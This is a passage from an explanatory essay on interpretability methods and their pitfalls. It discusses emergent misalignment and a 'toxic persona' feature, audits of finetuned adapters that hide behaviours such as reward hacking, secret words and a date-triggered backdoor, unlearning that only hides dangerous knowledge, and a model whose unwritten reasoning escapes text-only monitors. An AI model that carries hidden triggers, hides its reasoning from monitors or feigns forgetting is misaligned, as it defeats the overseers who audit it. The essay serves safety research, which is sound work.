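To test whether a direction carries some information, researchers often run the network on two inputs and copy the direction's value from one run into the other. Here is what happens with a direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
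|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction's value from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, just as it would if this direction represented the input. But neither of the direction's two units normally affects the output. Copying changes the output only because it switches on unit 2, which is otherwise dormant. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, both when the models recalled facts and when they predicted which person's name should complete a sentence.

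In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion also covers some explanations that most people would consider good, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The three-unit example doesn't depend on either point, so it is still a good reason not to treat a successful intervention as proof.

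In this example, neurons have an advantage over directions. Copying unit 1 or unit 2 on its own changes nothing, while copying unit 3 changes the output to 5, so testing one unit at a time gives the correct answer. The advantage disappears if researchers force a neuron to a value it never takes. For example, setting unit 2 to 2 also produces an output of 5.

### Parts that take over

A unit can also matter more than its ablation suggests, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

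These two effects can hide a layer's contribution, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that the correct token has a score of 10. One attention layer contributes 4 to this score, and a late MLP layer subtracts 2 from it. After researchers remove the attention layer, the MLP layer subtracts only 0.5, which is 1.5 less than before, and another attention layer adds 1.5 more than before. The score is now 10 − 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 9. A researcher who looked only at the change in the final score would conclude that the removed layer contributes 1 rather than 4.

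McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find compensation in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would train the network to compensate for missing parts. It is less clear why models trained without it also compensate.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot. Some of it came from the final step that rescales the residual stream. When one contribution disappears, this step can enlarge the rest, without any other part taking over the missing head's function. Because the repair varies so much, researchers can't correct for it by multiplying the measured effect of an ablation by a fixed number.

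These experiments concern attention, but facts in MLP neurons are also hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to a Chinese press report, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026).

Intervening on the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it name Borges instead of García Márquez. Someone who knew what these neurons did could have predicted that the model would stop giving the right answer. To predict "Borges", they would also have needed to know that other neurons still indicated a famous Latin American writer. Without that information, they might naturally have guessed that the model would answer "I don't know".

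### Combinations of harmless parts

A behaviour can also depend on a combination of concepts that no single neuron's label describes. Suppose a model refuses a request if its refusal score is above 5, and neurons for chemicals, quantities and step-by-step instructions each add 2 to the score. None of these labels refers to danger. The model answers when any two of the neurons are active, because the score is only 4, but refuses when all three are active and the score reaches 6. A researcher who activated the neurons one at a time on a neutral prompt would find no connection with refusal.

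There are too many combinations of neurons to test them all. Even a circuit of 200 neurons contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

Researchers can get around this for a specific task by keeping a small circuit and fixing everything else at its average, as Arora and colleagues did with singular and plural verbs. If the behaviour survives, the circuit includes the combinations that matter for it. But the result holds only for the kinds of sentence tested, and researchers have to choose the behaviour beforehand.

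### A feature for bad characters

Despite these problems, researchers have sometimes connected a unit to an important behaviour. One of the best examples involves a learned feature rather than a neuron. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o further on insecure code, it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was surprising because the extra training was so narrow.

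In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the extra training, picked out the features whose activity had risen most, and steered with them. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

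This is better evidence than a label alone, because steering changed the behaviour in both directions. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would misbehave. In some models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, it had risen even though the standard evaluation found no misaligned answers, so it could serve as an early warning. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

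The researchers found several features of this kind, though, so a model in which the toxic persona feature stays inactive could still be misaligned because of another one. They also started with models they knew to be misaligned, which told them what to look for. As with the dead salmon, some features will become more active by chance, so the most informative test of the feature is how well it identifies misalignment in models that weren't used to choose it.

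### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap tested whether ordinary neurons are useful for safety work without any training or labelled data. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a given topic, based on

- the passages that activate each neuron most
- an automated description of the neuron
- the tokens it promotes according to the J-lens

The chosen neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with what Smith and colleagues found for learned features. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a team that has thousands of labelled examples. Neurons are more attractive for detecting a new kind of misuse, when nobody has collected examples yet.

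The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, so they can substitute for those methods without further training. But this doesn't show that the neurons normally produce the behaviour, for the same reason that the smallpox reply doesn't.

Steering can also make a model's written answers worse, and Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that the model may still do well on multiple-choice questions when this happens. Comparisons between steering methods should therefore include some of the models' ordinary writing.

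Developers increasingly want detectors that work on a model's internal activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of that reasoning. This is a good reason to look inside the model, but not a reason to use neurons in particular, because a trained probe also looks inside.

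### Auditing finetuned models

Neurons seem more useful for finding out what extra training has done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that neurons tend to keep their original roles. If so, labels from the original model still apply, and an auditor can find the neurons that changed most and use their labels to see what they do.

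They tested this with 68 small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, called LoRA adapters. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief, a habit of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, or a secret word that the model gives hints about but never says. The other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor without knowing how any of the models had been trained, and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. 凤凰网 gives the results:

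| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

More than half of the increase from 40% to 75% that 凤凰网 emphasises came from steering along the changed directions, which doesn't require anyone to know what a neuron means. The neurons account for the rise from 61% to 75%, or about 24 more correct answers in 174 audits. That is a useful improvement, although the 174 audits cover only 58 models, so they contain less information than 174 separate cases would.

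Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using a description of each model's training. The description gives the correct answer, which makes grading easier, but the grader could share some of the auditor's mistakes. Human grading of a sample would show whether this affects the results.

In one of the models, the hidden behaviour was to bring up Israeli food, but only in 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still identified it correctly all three times when given the neuron readings. This result passes the test that testingthewaters proposed, because reading those prompts and the model's answers would not have revealed the behaviour.

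### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually test the model afterwards, and if it scores no better than guessing, the knowledge appears to be gone. Shone and Dunlap used the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the WMDP-cyber benchmark to examine 23 public models that had been trained by various methods to forget cybersecurity knowledge.

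When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

A model without the knowledge would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time by chance, and perhaps more often if the wording gives the answer away. Ranking it first more than half the time is well above chance, but to be sure how much of that comes from knowledge, one would want to run the same test on a model that had never learned about cybersecurity.

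The experiments inside the models are more convincing. In two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shift the model's activations in the same direction. Removing only this shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a shift can't add knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been there.

In some other models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their settings before unlearning brought back some of the correct answers. This is also good evidence that the answers were still in the models if the restored settings were the same for every question, because a few dozen settings can't contain hundreds of answers. If the researchers instead copied activations from the original model for each question, those activations might have contained part of the answer.

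The neurons also showed how these methods hide a model's knowledge. Some create something like a backdoor, a hidden rule by which text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of this type. Others let the model compute the answer but suppress it in the last layers, partly by raising the activations of neurons that are active on all text. These activations rise by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases, and by several hundred in a method called TAR.

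Researchers had evidence that unlearning is often superficial before anyone looked at the neurons. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and its accuracy on other forgotten facts returned to 88% of the original level, even though those facts couldn't be worked out from the ones used in retraining. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft study in which researchers recovered information just by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. This worked in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

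So researchers didn't need to examine neurons to discover that models keep this knowledge. Neurons help explain how it stays hidden, which could help developers design methods that remove more of it. In the remaining nine models, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be hidden in a way this test doesn't detect.

### Finding a behaviour and ruling one out

All these successes involve finding something that was there. The researchers knew that the OpenAI models were misaligned and which adapters had hidden behaviours, and they had a list of the facts that the unlearned models should have forgotten. A developer who wants to show that a new model has no hidden behaviour doesn't have this kind of information to check the results against.

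The audit's ten clean adapters allow only a rough estimate of how often an auditor raises false alarms. Even if an auditor raised none on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

Missed behaviours are the bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor identifies three quarters of those models and never raises a false alarm. On average it will declare 92.5 models clean, though 2.5 of them have a hidden behaviour. A clean verdict therefore lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 2.7%. But this calculation assumes the hidden behaviours resemble the ones used to test the auditor. If they are unfamiliar and the auditor finds only one in ten, a clean verdict lowers the probability only to 9.1%.

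Comparing a model with an earlier version makes the search easier, because everything that finetuning changed must be in the difference between them. But the comparison won't reveal a behaviour that the original model already had. To find that, researchers would have to search the whole model, and they understand very little of it if Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% for the best models is even roughly right. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

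Harabor and colleagues tried to make models safe without first finding their hidden behaviour. They were worried about the more than 9,000 models on the site Hugging Face with names indicating that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests, because whoever did this could also have added a backdoor. In 16 models with known backdoors, the team steered along a direction based on six general questions that earlier researchers had used to detect such models. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a backdoored model wouldn't know the trigger.
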